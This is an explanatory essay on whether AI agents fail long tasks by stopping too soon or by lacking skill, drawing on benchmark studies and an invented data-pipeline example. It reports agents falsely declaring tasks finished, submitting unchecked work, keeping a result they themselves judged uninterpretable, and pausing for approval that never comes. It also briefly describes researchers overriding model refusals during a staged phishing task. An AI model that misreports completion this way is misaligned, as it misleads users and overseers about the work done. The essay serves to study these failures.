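# Why AI agents fail long tasks: stopping too soon or lacking the skill

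## What it means for an agent to fail from unwillingness or from inability

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. Agents write software, run experiments and operate office programs, and they succeed less often as their tasks get longer. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame disposition, arguing that agents hedge, wait for permission or quit while they could still have succeeded. Others blame competence, arguing that mistakes compound, agents recover from them badly, and more effort would not have helped. This section calls the first kind of failure "unwilling" and the second "unable", where "unwilling" means only that the model's outputs tend to end the work early, without implying motives or feelings.

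### The loop, the harness and the budget

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic design of an AI agent, which has changed little since. A program sends the model a prompt with the goal and the kinds of action available. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a command for the computer to run. The program runs the command, adds the action and its output to the prompt, and sends the prompt back, so at every step the model works from the original goal and a history of its actions and their results.

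The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, instructions, memory and rules for ending a run, which is one attempt at one task from first action to last. Most harnesses also set a budget, which limits the actions, time or text a run can use.

The following invented task serves as an example here and later. A chain of forty shops has a data pipeline, a series of programs that collects each night's sales records, cleans them and writes a table of totals for the finance department. The totals have been wrong since a software upgrade. The agent must find out why, repair the programs, recompute the past thirty days and check the new totals against the bank's figures. A skilled engineer would need about a day, and the agent gets 200 actions. The pipeline has three faults. One shop's records now carry dates in a different format, a currency conversion runs twice, and the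 pipeline counts some sales twice. The double counting shows up only once the first two faults are fixed.

The model usually decides when a run is over, often only implicitly. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the loop continues until the model replies without a tool call (a request for the harness to do something). According to GitHub's documentation, the model also decides in its Copilot agent, which has separate signals for when the agent has stopped processing and when the task is complete. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed seventeen widely used agent frameworks, chosen for coverage and not at random, and found that thirteen rely on some signal from the model to decide whether to continue.

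If the agent repairing the pipeline writes "Next I will recompute the March data" and attaches no command, many harnesses treat the message as its final one. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used a similar rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have taken an action. OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, marks such a run as "finished", although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

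### How a run can end

| Ending | In the pipeline task |
|---|---|
| Correct result | The agent repairs all three faults, recomputes the thirty days and submits totals that match the bank's. |
| Wrong result | The agent does every part of the job, but its repair of the double counting also deletes genuine sales. |
| Explicit surrender | At action 70 the agent reports that it cannot find out why the totals are still off. |
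| False finish | The agent repairs two faults and reports that the pipeline works. |
| Pause for permission | The agent repairs two faults and asks whether it should go on. Nobody is there to answer. |
| Timeout | Action 200 arrives while the agent is still editing. |
| Harness fault | The connection to the model breaks at action 90 and the harness closes the run. |

Surrender, false finish and the pause are early stops because the agent ends the run itself with required work unfinished and budget left. A false finish is harder to distinguish from a wrong result than the table suggests, and researchers often do not separate the two. For instance, *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) sorts failed runs into five groups, one of which, "done but wrong", covers any run that the agent declares complete and the evaluator rejects.

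All of the bad endings occur in practice. In a telecom support task from the study by Wang and colleagues, an agent measured a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second and called the function that declares the job done, though the task required at least 200. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a model that had to carry out a complete research project. It stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds with the message "Ready for your next instruction," when it had a hypothesis but no experiment.

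Harness faults are easy to overlook because the record may still contain an answer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned a public collection of failed runs and looked separately at the 58 from a hand-built team of agents. In 26 of these, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the lead agent, and the harness then output a final answer that no agent had written. Such runs are not evidence about disposition or competence, so anyone counting failures should exclude them first.

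### A test: would going on have worked?

Suppose the agent stops at action 60 with two faults repaired. The failure is dispositional if the same model would probably have found the double counting and finished had it kept working, with nothing else added. It is a competence failure if further work by the same model would not have repaired the result.

"Nothing else added" means that the agent gets no new skills and no information from outside. A log file that it could have opened with its own tools counts as part of the work. The budget also has to stay fixed, because ability here always means ability within some budget. Given ten million actions, an agent might find the right repair by trial and error, so without a fixed budget almost any failure could be attributed to unwillingness.

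The test is a version of an old idea in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities calls the conditional analysis. It holds that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. For a language model, we can define "trying" by behaviour, without settling whether models have intentions. An output is aimed at a task if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. For example, an agent is trying to repair a data pipeline if its repairs match whichever faults someone plants there, but not if it gives the same general advice on data quality every time. On a long task the agent also has to keep trying, so the test is about going on rather than starting.

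Philosophers have found counterexamples to the conditional analysis, and two of them also apply to agents. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red candy, who would take a piece if he chose to but cannot bring himself to choose it. The conditional analysis implies that he is able to take one, but Lehrer concluded that he is not, as does the encyclopedia. A model might be in a similar position if training had made it so prone to ask for approval that no ordinary instruction got it past the second fault. The definition above would still classify its failure as dispositional. That label seems right for diagnosing failures, but it does not distinguish a tendency that one line in the prompt can change from one that requires retraining.

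The other counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so the conditional is false, yet she can surely make such putts. Likewise, we can't conclude much about a model from one failed run. Romy Jaster instead defines ability by a success rate, so that someone can do something if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to do it. This fits language models better than the original analysis does, because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model restarted from the same point will take different paths.

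### Where the test is hard to apply

Using a success rate makes the difference between unwillingness and inability a matter of degree. Suppose the model continues fifty times from action 60, where the run stopped. If 45 continuations succeed, the stop was the problem, and if only one does, it was not. If twenty succeed, the word "probably" in the definition is too vague to settle the case. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which is about how training changes a model's reasoning, uses the same kind of scale. Under a fixed computing budget, it separates tasks with practically no chance of success from those whose chance exceeds a chosen threshold, with a band of unstable cases between them. There is no reason to expect failures on long tasks to fall only outside that band.

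A model that has stopped needs a message to continue, and that message can give it new information. In one arm of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, when the agent stopped, the harness told it that the task was not yet complete and that it should use defaults for whatever it did not know. This message merely prompts an agent that had paused for permission to go on, but it tells one that had declared the pipeline repaired something new, quite possibly the fact it was missing. A success after such a message therefore does not show that persistence alone would have been enough.

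It is also unclear how much of the stopping is due to the model. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the rule for ending a run but kept the model's configuration, instructions and tools the same. From checkpoints where the work was incomplete but still recoverable, agents stopped prematurely in 40 of 66 runs under one rule and in none of 66 under another, called evidence-carrying termination. Anyone who saw the results for only one rule would have attributed them to the model's willingness or unwillingness to continue.

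Reducing premature stops may not produce many more successes. On three kinds of fault that were new to the system, the better rule cut premature stops from 6 of 18 to none, while completions (counted over 36 runs, half of them starting from finished work) rose from 30 to 31. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they illustrate why the counterfactual has to be tested by experiment, since a run that no longer stops early can still fail.

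The test accounts for agents that stop too early but not for those that stop too late. An agent might have correct totals by action 150, never consider whether to submit them, and keep improving the code until it breaks something or the budget runs out. More work would not have saved this run, so under a strict reading of the definition it is a competence failure, even though the agent had the skill to repair the pipeline and lacked only a sense of when to stop. This case is a large part of the reason for a third view, which treats stopping well as a skill in itself.

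### Why the ending does not reveal the cause

Attributing early stops to disposition and timeouts to competence is no substitute for the counterfactual, because the same ending can have either cause. In the pipeline example, two runs stop at action 60 with the same message, "Two faults repaired. Shall I continue?" In the first, the agent has just noticed that some sales appear twice and has 140 actions left to deal with it, so it would very likely have succeeded if it had continued. In the second, the agent has spent thirty actions searching for the remaining discrepancy and has no lead, so it probably would have failed anyway.

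In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents pursue cases on behalf of patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called "finish" with required work open. The paper's analysis attributes the failures mainly to agents not finding the route to the goal, even though so many early exits might suggest a disposition to stop too soon. Early exits were much less common in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long command-line tasks. They made up only 19% of unresolved runs, while 79% hit the 90-minute limit with the agent still working.

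A timeout, like an early stop, can have different causes. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* tested agents on a partly masked screen and distinguished two kinds of timeout. Some agents used up their turns because they could not tell which element on the screen they needed. Others ran out while making normal progress on long tasks, such as collecting several invoices from an inbox. An agent can also keep a run going while doing hardly any work. Wang and colleagues, in the study of dependability, describe an agent that messaged the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. This was in effect a pause for permission, although the agent never ended the run.

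Suppose an agent attempts the pipeline 100 times, stops early in 60 runs, and continues in the other 40, of which 30 succeed. Its measured success rate is 30%, but its rate among the runs it continued is 75%. If the 60 stopped runs were as likely to succeed as the others, continuing them would have produced 45 more successes and raised the total to 75%. If the agent stopped those runs because it was lost, none would have succeeded and the total would have stayed at 30%. A count of how the runs ended gives the success rate among runs the agent happened to continue, but not the rate if it had been made to continue them all.

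In its testing guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests signs to look for in the record of an agent's work. It calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with underlying capability and a small, general fix would remove it. Examples include doing part of a task and proposing that someone else do the rest, waiting for approval, and giving up with plenty of budget left. According to METR, an attentive person without expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct such failures, and they should consistently err in the same direction. Always underestimating how much work remains fits this pattern, but METR counts estimates that err in both directions among the "real" limitations. It puts giving up too easily on one approach in a third group, "tradeoffs", along with persisting too long with a hopeless one, because a simple correction for either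 can produce the other. METR describes the scheme as informed guesswork that it has not tested.

### What hangs on the answer

Failures from unwillingness may be easy to fix. METR suggests that an agent that submits its answer without checking it may need only light training, or a harness that displays the remaining budget and reminds it to check. When an agent fails this way, its measured success understates what the model can do, and a revised prompt may reveal much more. When it fails because it lacks the skill, the measured figure is close to the truth, and improvement has to come from a better model or outside help.

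The same doubt applies to an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It also applies to safety tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, where a harmless outcome may only mean that the model stopped early.

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure their agents' ability rather than their willingness. Whenever a model refused a step, a person replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would make a plan, then let it continue. In a task that involved a phishing email (staged, with the target's consent), a person made ten such edits, affecting about 6% of the agent's actions. These edits were usually enough to prevent further refusals. The agents still completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks.

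## The case that agents stop too soon

Models have become far better at programming since those experiments, so an agent that stops early now leaves undone more work that it could have done. Those who blame disposition attribute many early stops to training and instructions, which can lead an agent to submit partial work or wait for an approval that never comes.

People also stop too soon. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt its test tasks, with bonuses for success and for speed. According to Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, this gave people a reason to guess quickly or to give up and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Reviewers who watched the recordings saw some of them abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities, so giving up didn't show that they couldn't program. On this view, models have a similar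 habit from their training as assistants. Doing the first part of a task and then checking back is often right when a user is present, but it makes an unattended run fail because nobody is there to tell the model to continue.

### METR's failed runs

Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs and gave each a single label. The sample had 31 runs by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They labeled 16 of the o1 failures "premature task abandonment", against 8 of the GPT-4 failures. GPT-4's most common problem was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 of its failures but only 2 of o1's. It looked as if agents had learned to recover from mistakes and now most often failed by quitting.

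The category is broader than its name suggests, covering both agents that abandon the task partway and submit a nonsensical answer and agents that submit a solution without checking it. Often the agent had not yet looked at all the code or information it needed. In the pipeline task, an agent that repairs two faults but never compares its totals with the bank's would get the same label as one that makes up the totals at action 20. The first agent might well have succeeded with a little more work, but the second may have had no idea how to continue.

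Kwa and colleagues caution that o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did, since it solved more of the easy ones, and that the result may reflect quirks of o1. The two models also used different harnesses. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, whereas o1 proposed and rated six possible actions at each step, and its harness carried out the highest-rated one. This difference could easily change how often a run ends in a hasty submission.

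Comparing shares can also mislead, because when one kind of failure nearly disappears, the others make up more of what is left. Excluding failures from repeated actions, premature abandonment accounts for 8 of 19 GPT-4 failures (42%) and 16 of 30 o1 failures (53%), a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. The counts are good evidence that both models often submitted too early, but weak evidence that the problem was growing. Both models are also several generations old, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

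### Similar skill, different stopping habits

Better evidence comes from comparing models of similar skill that stop at different points. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) gave agents an empty folder and a document describing a software library, and asked them to build the whole library. Each of the 104 tasks came from a real open-source project, and the score came from the project's own tests, which the agents could not see. The agents had no turn limit, and nobody answered their questions.

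The study counts a run as an "early termination" if the agent declares the work finished within 100 turns, and as a "non-finish" if the agent never declares it finished, either because it stops to wait for the user or because the system times out.

| Model | Average turns | Early termination | Non-finish | Tests passed | Libraries passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 181 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% | 5 of 104 |
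| GPT-5 | 78 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% | 1 of 104 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 70 | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% | 1 of 104 |

Claude Sonnet 4 almost always worked past 100 turns and then declared the library finished. GPT-5 did so in only about 2% of its runs. It typically set up the library's structure and then asked whether to proceed. The non-finish figure doesn't separate these pauses from timeouts, but GPT-5's longest run lasted 165 turns, fewer than Claude Sonnet 4's average, so probably few of its runs were cut off during steady work. Ding and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's training suits it better to collaborating with a person than to working alone.

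GPT-5 could program well enough to pass about as many tests in 78 turns as another model, Kimi K2, did in 275. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a different benchmark, with 108 tasks involving everyday and professional software such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. GPT-5 completed 30.6% of the tasks, about the same share as Claude Sonnet 4 (29.9%). The system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the task) told agents to work independently and not to ask for confirmation.

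One would expect this pattern if the two models had similar skill and GPT-5 fell behind mainly because it waited. However, the benchmarks differ in their tasks, their harnesses and, above all, their length. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 27 turns on the office tasks and 181 on the libraries, so it may just be better at long programming jobs. Ding and colleagues partly credit the Claude models' context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which was several times larger than that of most of the other models.

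The two Qwen3 models are a closer comparison because they are versions of one model with different training. The "Thinking" version reasons at length before it acts. It never used the harness's planning tool, and in about half its runs it stopped early and declared the library finished. Ding and colleagues suspect that it concludes from its reasoning that the code works instead of running it, though they did not test this. The "Instruct" version averaged 213 turns, three times as many as the Thinking version, and passed 17.9% of the tests, compared with 13.8%. If stopping early explains the difference, it lowered the Thinking version's score by about four percentage points.

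### Context anxiety

A long run can fill the context window. In an account of its work on harnesses for long programming jobs, Anthropic reports that some models begin to wrap up when, by their own estimate, they are approaching the limit. It calls this behaviour "context anxiety". The estimate may be wrong, so a model could stop while it still has plenty of room.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the behaviour strongly. The usual remedy for a full context is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary and the same agent carries on. Anthropic found that this was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, compaction preserves continuity instead of giving the agent a clean slate, so the tendency to wrap up can persist.

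A context reset did work. The harness clears the context and starts a new agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. In the pipeline task, the old agent might write that it has repaired two faults, that some sales still appear twice, and that the next step is to find the source of the duplicates. The new agent starts with nearly all of its context free. The method adds cost and delay, and anything the old agent leaves out of the note is lost unless the new one rediscovers it.

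This seems to support the dispositional view, because the same model went on working once its context was fresh. But Anthropic also used resets because models lose track of a long task as the context fills. A reset removes both the cue to wrap up and the clutter, so either change could explain better results afterwards. Anthropic gives no measurements that would separate the two effects.

Anthropic reports that this tendency largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5 without any special treatment, and the engineer dropped resets and ran that model in one continuous session with automatic compaction. This suggests that context anxiety came from how particular models were trained and is not an inevitable effect of long contexts. But Opus 4.5 was also generally more capable, so its longer runs do not show what a change in persistence alone would achieve.

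### What instructions can and cannot change

The Tool Decathlon shows that clear instructions do not always prevent early stopping, though they should help if agents stop early out of habit. Its system prompt included an instruction to work alone and a warning that declaring a task complete would end the run immediately, with no chance to return to it. One task was to analyze pop singles from the 1940s, with a separate sheet for each year. The model Grok-Code-Fast-1 completed the sheet for 1940, wrote that the same steps could be applied to the other nine years, and declared the task done.

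Li and colleagues call this "laziness". The model had just shown that it could do the work, which suggests it was unwilling to continue, but the turn limit makes the case less clear. The agent stopped at turn 66 of 100, and at the same pace the other nine years would have taken almost 600 more turns. It could have finished only by working much faster, perhaps with one program that looped over all the sheets. That is quite plausible once the method for the first year exists, but the run doesn't show whether this model would have managed it.

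The same study hints that such endings matter more widely. Its researchers sorted the tasks into three groups by the average number of turns models spent on them, and found no significant difference in difficulty between the middle group and the longest. They suggest that models may be ending some tasks before exploring enough. Sorting by turns could itself produce this result, because a task that most models abandon early has a low average and is therefore grouped with tasks that are supposed to be easier.

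Instructions can also affect how much work an agent takes on. Anthropic's engineer gave Claude prompts of one to four sentences asking for a complete application. On its own, the model started building without a specification and produced a modest application. When a separate Claude agent, told to be ambitious, first expanded the prompt into a full specification, the builder made an application with more features. This was still true with Opus 4.6, the newest model in the account. Because a Claude model rather than a person wrote the more ambitious specification, the first builder had probably been attempting less than it could do. However, the evidence is one engineer's experience with a few applications, and the version with the specification also did more work and cost more.

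For a model that already persists, the choice of harness may matter little. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in three harnesses, each with its own tools and way of running the agent. In the experiment with evidence-carrying termination, by contrast, changing the stopping rule greatly changed how often agents stopped. These results suggest that the effect of outside pressure to keep working depends on how prone the model is to stop, so a prompt that helps one model may do nothing for another.

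### Early stops in newer agents

Agents in 2026 still sometimes stop for no apparent reason. The agent that ended a research project with "Ready for your next instruction" ran on Qwen3.7-max. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* classes this stop as premature termination, which it defines as giving up at the first sign of difficulty in carrying out the work. But the agent had not yet run anything, so it had met no difficulty. The study also warns that limits on time and text may contribute to premature stops in general, but they can hardly explain this one, which came after four turns.

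Two other runs in the study ended similarly but received different labels. In one, Qwen3.7-max started a forecasting job in the background, said it would check the results when they were ready, and asked what the user would like it to focus on next. The harness then shut down the unfinished job. The study classes this as a failure to interact with the environment because the agent mistook an unattended run for a chat. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model for a medical imaging task and ended its turn, relying on a tool that was supposed to wake it later. The session closed before that happened and the agent delivered nothing, which the study classes as a failure of delivery.

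All three agents ended their turns with the main work undone, but only one counts as a premature termination, so the official count is probably too low. Across 800 runs by eight combinations of model and harness, premature termination, tinkering with minor settings and sticking to a dead end together account for only about 3% of all the failures that the study's automated judge recorded. The last two, if anything, involve too much persistence with one approach.

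A more common pattern may be better evidence that agents stop too soon. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a serious flaw during the final review of its work, wrote it down, and then submitted its conclusion unchanged. One agent reported that its simple forecasting method beat a neural network by 22.4%. In its review, the agent wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and that the result was therefore uninterpretable. A fair comparison would have taken about one more line of code, but the agent left the 22.4% figure at the top of its report.

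The agent had identified the remaining work, which was small, so a lack of technical skill is an unlikely explanation. The study still classifies the pattern as a missing ability to check one's work and act on the result. It also notes that nothing in the system required the review to lead to changes in the report. An agent that was asked for a review and wrote one may have followed its instructions exactly. The study describes its labels for this group of failures as less certain than its others because they require a judgment about the agent's reasoning.

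### Why counting endings is not enough

Most of the evidence above records how runs ended but not why. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents research tasks that involved training language models, often for many hours. One agent started a training job that needed about 10 hours, decided it was going too slowly, and killed it with about 21 hours of budget left. Wu and colleagues call this "impatience", but the agent gave up on only one method and looked for a faster one. METR would class that as a tradeoff, not a spurious failure.

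GPT-5 also ended runs early in that study, but for a different reason. Once training began, it fell into a rapid loop of actions when it should have waited. A prompt telling it to keep going would probably not have helped, because it was already doing too much. A simple count of short runs would not distinguish these failures from GPT-5's pauses for permission in the library tasks.

Defenders of the view can reply that if early stopping were only a symptom of being lost, models of similar ability should stop at similar rates, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 paused only because it lacked skill. However, it doesn't show how much more GPT-5 would have achieved without pausing. GPT-5 passed many tests per turn, but the early turns of a project may bring the easiest gains, so another hundred turns might not have been as productive.

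Ding and colleagues capped Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different numbers of turns and found that its score rose steadily between 50 and 200 turns, then hardly at all. They take this as a sign that the remaining problems lie in reasoning and planning. The initial rise supports the idea that cutting work short lowers the score. The flat part is less informative, because without any cap the model stopped after 182 turns on average. Raising a limit that the model seldom reaches does not make it work longer, so the experiment does not show whether working longer would have helped.

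In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 see the tests while it worked. The share of tests it passed rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. This model rarely stopped early, so its original failures seem to come more from a lack of information than from a lack of persistence. But an agent can also use visible tests to check whether it has finished, so part of the gain may have come from runs it would otherwise have ended too soon.

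Comparing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 gives a rough estimate of how much stopping too soon matters. If that habit explained the whole gap between them, a more persistent GPT-5 would have matched Claude Sonnet 4. It would have passed 37% of the tests instead of 22%, but it would still have produced only five fully working libraries out of 104, up from one.

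## The case that agents cannot carry long work through

Those who blame a lack of skill argue that agents plan poorly, make small mistakes and repair too few of them, and that these problems cause most long runs to fail even when the agent doesn't stop early.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task takes N steps, every step must succeed, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. It gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, and all N with probability p^N. It succeeds half the time when p^N = 0.5, which means the task length is N = ln 0.5 / ln p.

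An agent that gets 99% of steps right (p = 0.99) reaches its 50% point at about 69 steps. It completes only 13% of tasks with 200 steps, the whole budget in the pipeline example, and it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 22 steps. The formula applies to an agent that carries out every step, so more persistence can't improve these figures.

Real agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its slips in time, a step ruins the run only when the agent slips (probability 1 − p) and then fails to repair the slip (probability 1 − r). The failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of completing the task becomes [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^N. At p = 0.99, this makes a large difference:

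| Share of slips repaired | Length with 50% success | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 steps | 13% |
| 50% | 138 steps | 37% |
| 90% | 693 steps | 82% |
| 99% | 6,931 steps | 98% |

Halving the share of its mistakes that an agent fails to fix lengthens the tasks it can complete as much as halving how often it makes them. An agent that rarely makes mistakes can therefore still fail at long tasks because it recovers from them poorly.

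*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the version in which agents don't recover from errors, and emphasizes its hopeful side. Raising p, the chance of getting each step right, from 99% to 99.5% looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps, but it doubles the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. On this account, models can become able to complete much longer tasks without becoming more persistent.

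### When slips are not independent

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step and in every task, which means a constant hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next unit of length, given no failure so far). Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes about 51% of its 200-step tasks rather than the 13% the formula gives, because it always completes the tasks where it makes no mistakes. Using an average success rate in the formula can therefore underestimate how often agents complete long tasks.

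The assumption also fails when one error makes the next more likely. This makes no difference if the first error ruins the run. But if the agent can recover, each uncorrected error can lead to others, and the run may deteriorate faster than the formula predicts.

Steps also differ in importance. Many of the 200 actions in the pipeline task would only inspect files, and a mistyped command there would waste one action. But misunderstanding which sales count as duplicates would make the totals wrong. The number of steps that must all succeed is usually smaller than the number of actions, and nobody knows it in advance. The formula therefore shows how errors could make long runs fail, but it can't predict how often they do.

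### A test with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge. Since the model only had to answer each turn, stopping early could not explain a failure.

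The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant error rate, that would mean getting only about 95% of turns right. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty seems to lie in keeping the total correct while doing both.

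Larger models lasted for many more turns, although the task needed no extra knowledge and the smaller models could already do a single step. This supports the competence view, since reliability at simple work improved with size. However, the test differs greatly from ordinary agent work. An agent with a command line could write a short program to add the numbers, and a realistic task offers many possible actions and more than one good plan. Experiments that give agents a verified route come closer to real work.

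### Self-conditioning

Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs got longer, even when Sinha and colleagues judged each update separately from earlier errors in the total. The growing context could have caused this, or the models' own mistakes in that context could have. To separate the two causes, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

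Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this second effect, in which a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context. They suggest it follows from how models learn to predict text, because the most likely continuation of a record full of errors includes more errors.

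Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they got worse as the researchers added errors. Qwen3's thinking models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may reward getting the answer right over continuing a pattern. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and in the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers. Asking non-thinking models to reason step by step did not eliminate the effect of earlier errors.

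Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without thinking, even the largest models could add no more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Today's leading agents run on thinking models, so self-conditioning in this simple form probably explains few of their failures.

Self-conditioning might still matter in messier work. Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that behavior resembling self-conditioning accounted for about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough, because an agent can also repeat a failed action when it can't find a better one.

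### Mistakes that stay in the environment

One remedy for self-conditioning is to remove mistakes from the history. In the adding task, showing a model only its most recent turns let it continue for longer. But an agent's mistake may also have changed a file or a database, and deleting the record doesn't undo that change. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail, adds that clearing the context also removes the diagnosis of the failure.

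Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this with newer models in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). In their main experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by using tools to find the right entry for each square. The researchers froze 319 runs about two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had entered something wrong. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run from the same grid but with different versions of the history. The score was the share of the next few unsolved squares that were correct at the end.

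With the original history, the models got 50% of these squares right. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value lowered the score to 44%. Keeping the mistake visible and adding a note that identified it and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. The helpful note differed from the rewritten history in other ways too, such as coming as a user's message and making clear that work remained, so truthfulness alone may not explain the difference.

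In another experiment, a note that pointed out the wrong entry without giving the right one had no clear effect. This suggests that the models needed the right entry more than they needed to be told about the error, as the competence view would predict. But 71% of the continuations in the main experiment used all 24 allowed steps, so the step limit may account for some of the failed repairs.

Training a model to correct itself is also hard. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. Performance hardly improved even on simple tasks, and models that caught their own errors often repeated them.

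### How coding agents recover

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 ordinary programming runs by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. The assumption that agents never recover from errors is therefore clearly too pessimistic.

The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. After that error, agents typically had one more step before the point after which no agent recovered. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder, but the command failed without a message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first visible error came 21 steps after the mistake, at step 23.

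Once a run could no longer recover, the agent gave up promptly in only 18% of cases. In 24% it mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps, and in 15% it repeated the same failing approach, so these agents did not lack persistence. But Zhao and colleagues judged in hindsight that a run was beyond recovery because it never recovered, so they can't rule out that a different continuation would have succeeded.

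Their classification of causes supports the competence view less than it first appears to. They attribute only 33% of decisive errors to missing knowledge or an inability to carry out a reasonable strategy. In 58%, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, most often by acting on an unchecked assumption. Continuing would not have fixed such a run unless the agent also revisited the assumption, but a habit of checking may be easier to teach than missing knowledge.

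These labels are fairly reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted them, and two people then reviewed each failed run. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. But both reviewers started from the same draft, so they may have shared some of its mistakes.

### Running out of time

The competence view also fits the results of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, where 518 of 660 unresolved runs timed out with the agent still working. The benchmark grades each run from 0 to 1 according to the subtasks completed, and counts a task as resolved at 0.95. Most of the timed-out runs were far from complete, with average grades between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

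Only 14 of the 124 early exits had reached a grade of 0.75 or more. In half of these, a model stopped work on the same legal task with about 20 minutes left. If the agents had completed the task in all 14 runs, the overall pass rate would have risen from 6.4% to 8.2%. Completing all 124 would have raised it to 22%, but many of those runs stopped with most of the work undone.

The breakdown leaves out 72 unresolved runs, since seventeen models on 46 tasks make 782 runs, of which 50 passed. Even if all 72 were early exits, timeouts would still make up 71%.

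A more serious problem is that the 90-minute limit may have caused many of the timeouts. The average run lasted 89 minutes, and a model that generates text slowly would time out more often regardless of its skill. The benchmark's designers also adjusted the tasks by running one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, under the same limit until the tasks were hard but still solvable in principle. But the low grades suggest a few more minutes would not have been enough to finish most runs. At a steady pace, an agent with a grade of 0.35 after 90 minutes would need more than four hours in total, and one with 0.10 would need 15 hours. Progress is rarely steady, though, so only longer runs could show how many of these agents would have finished.

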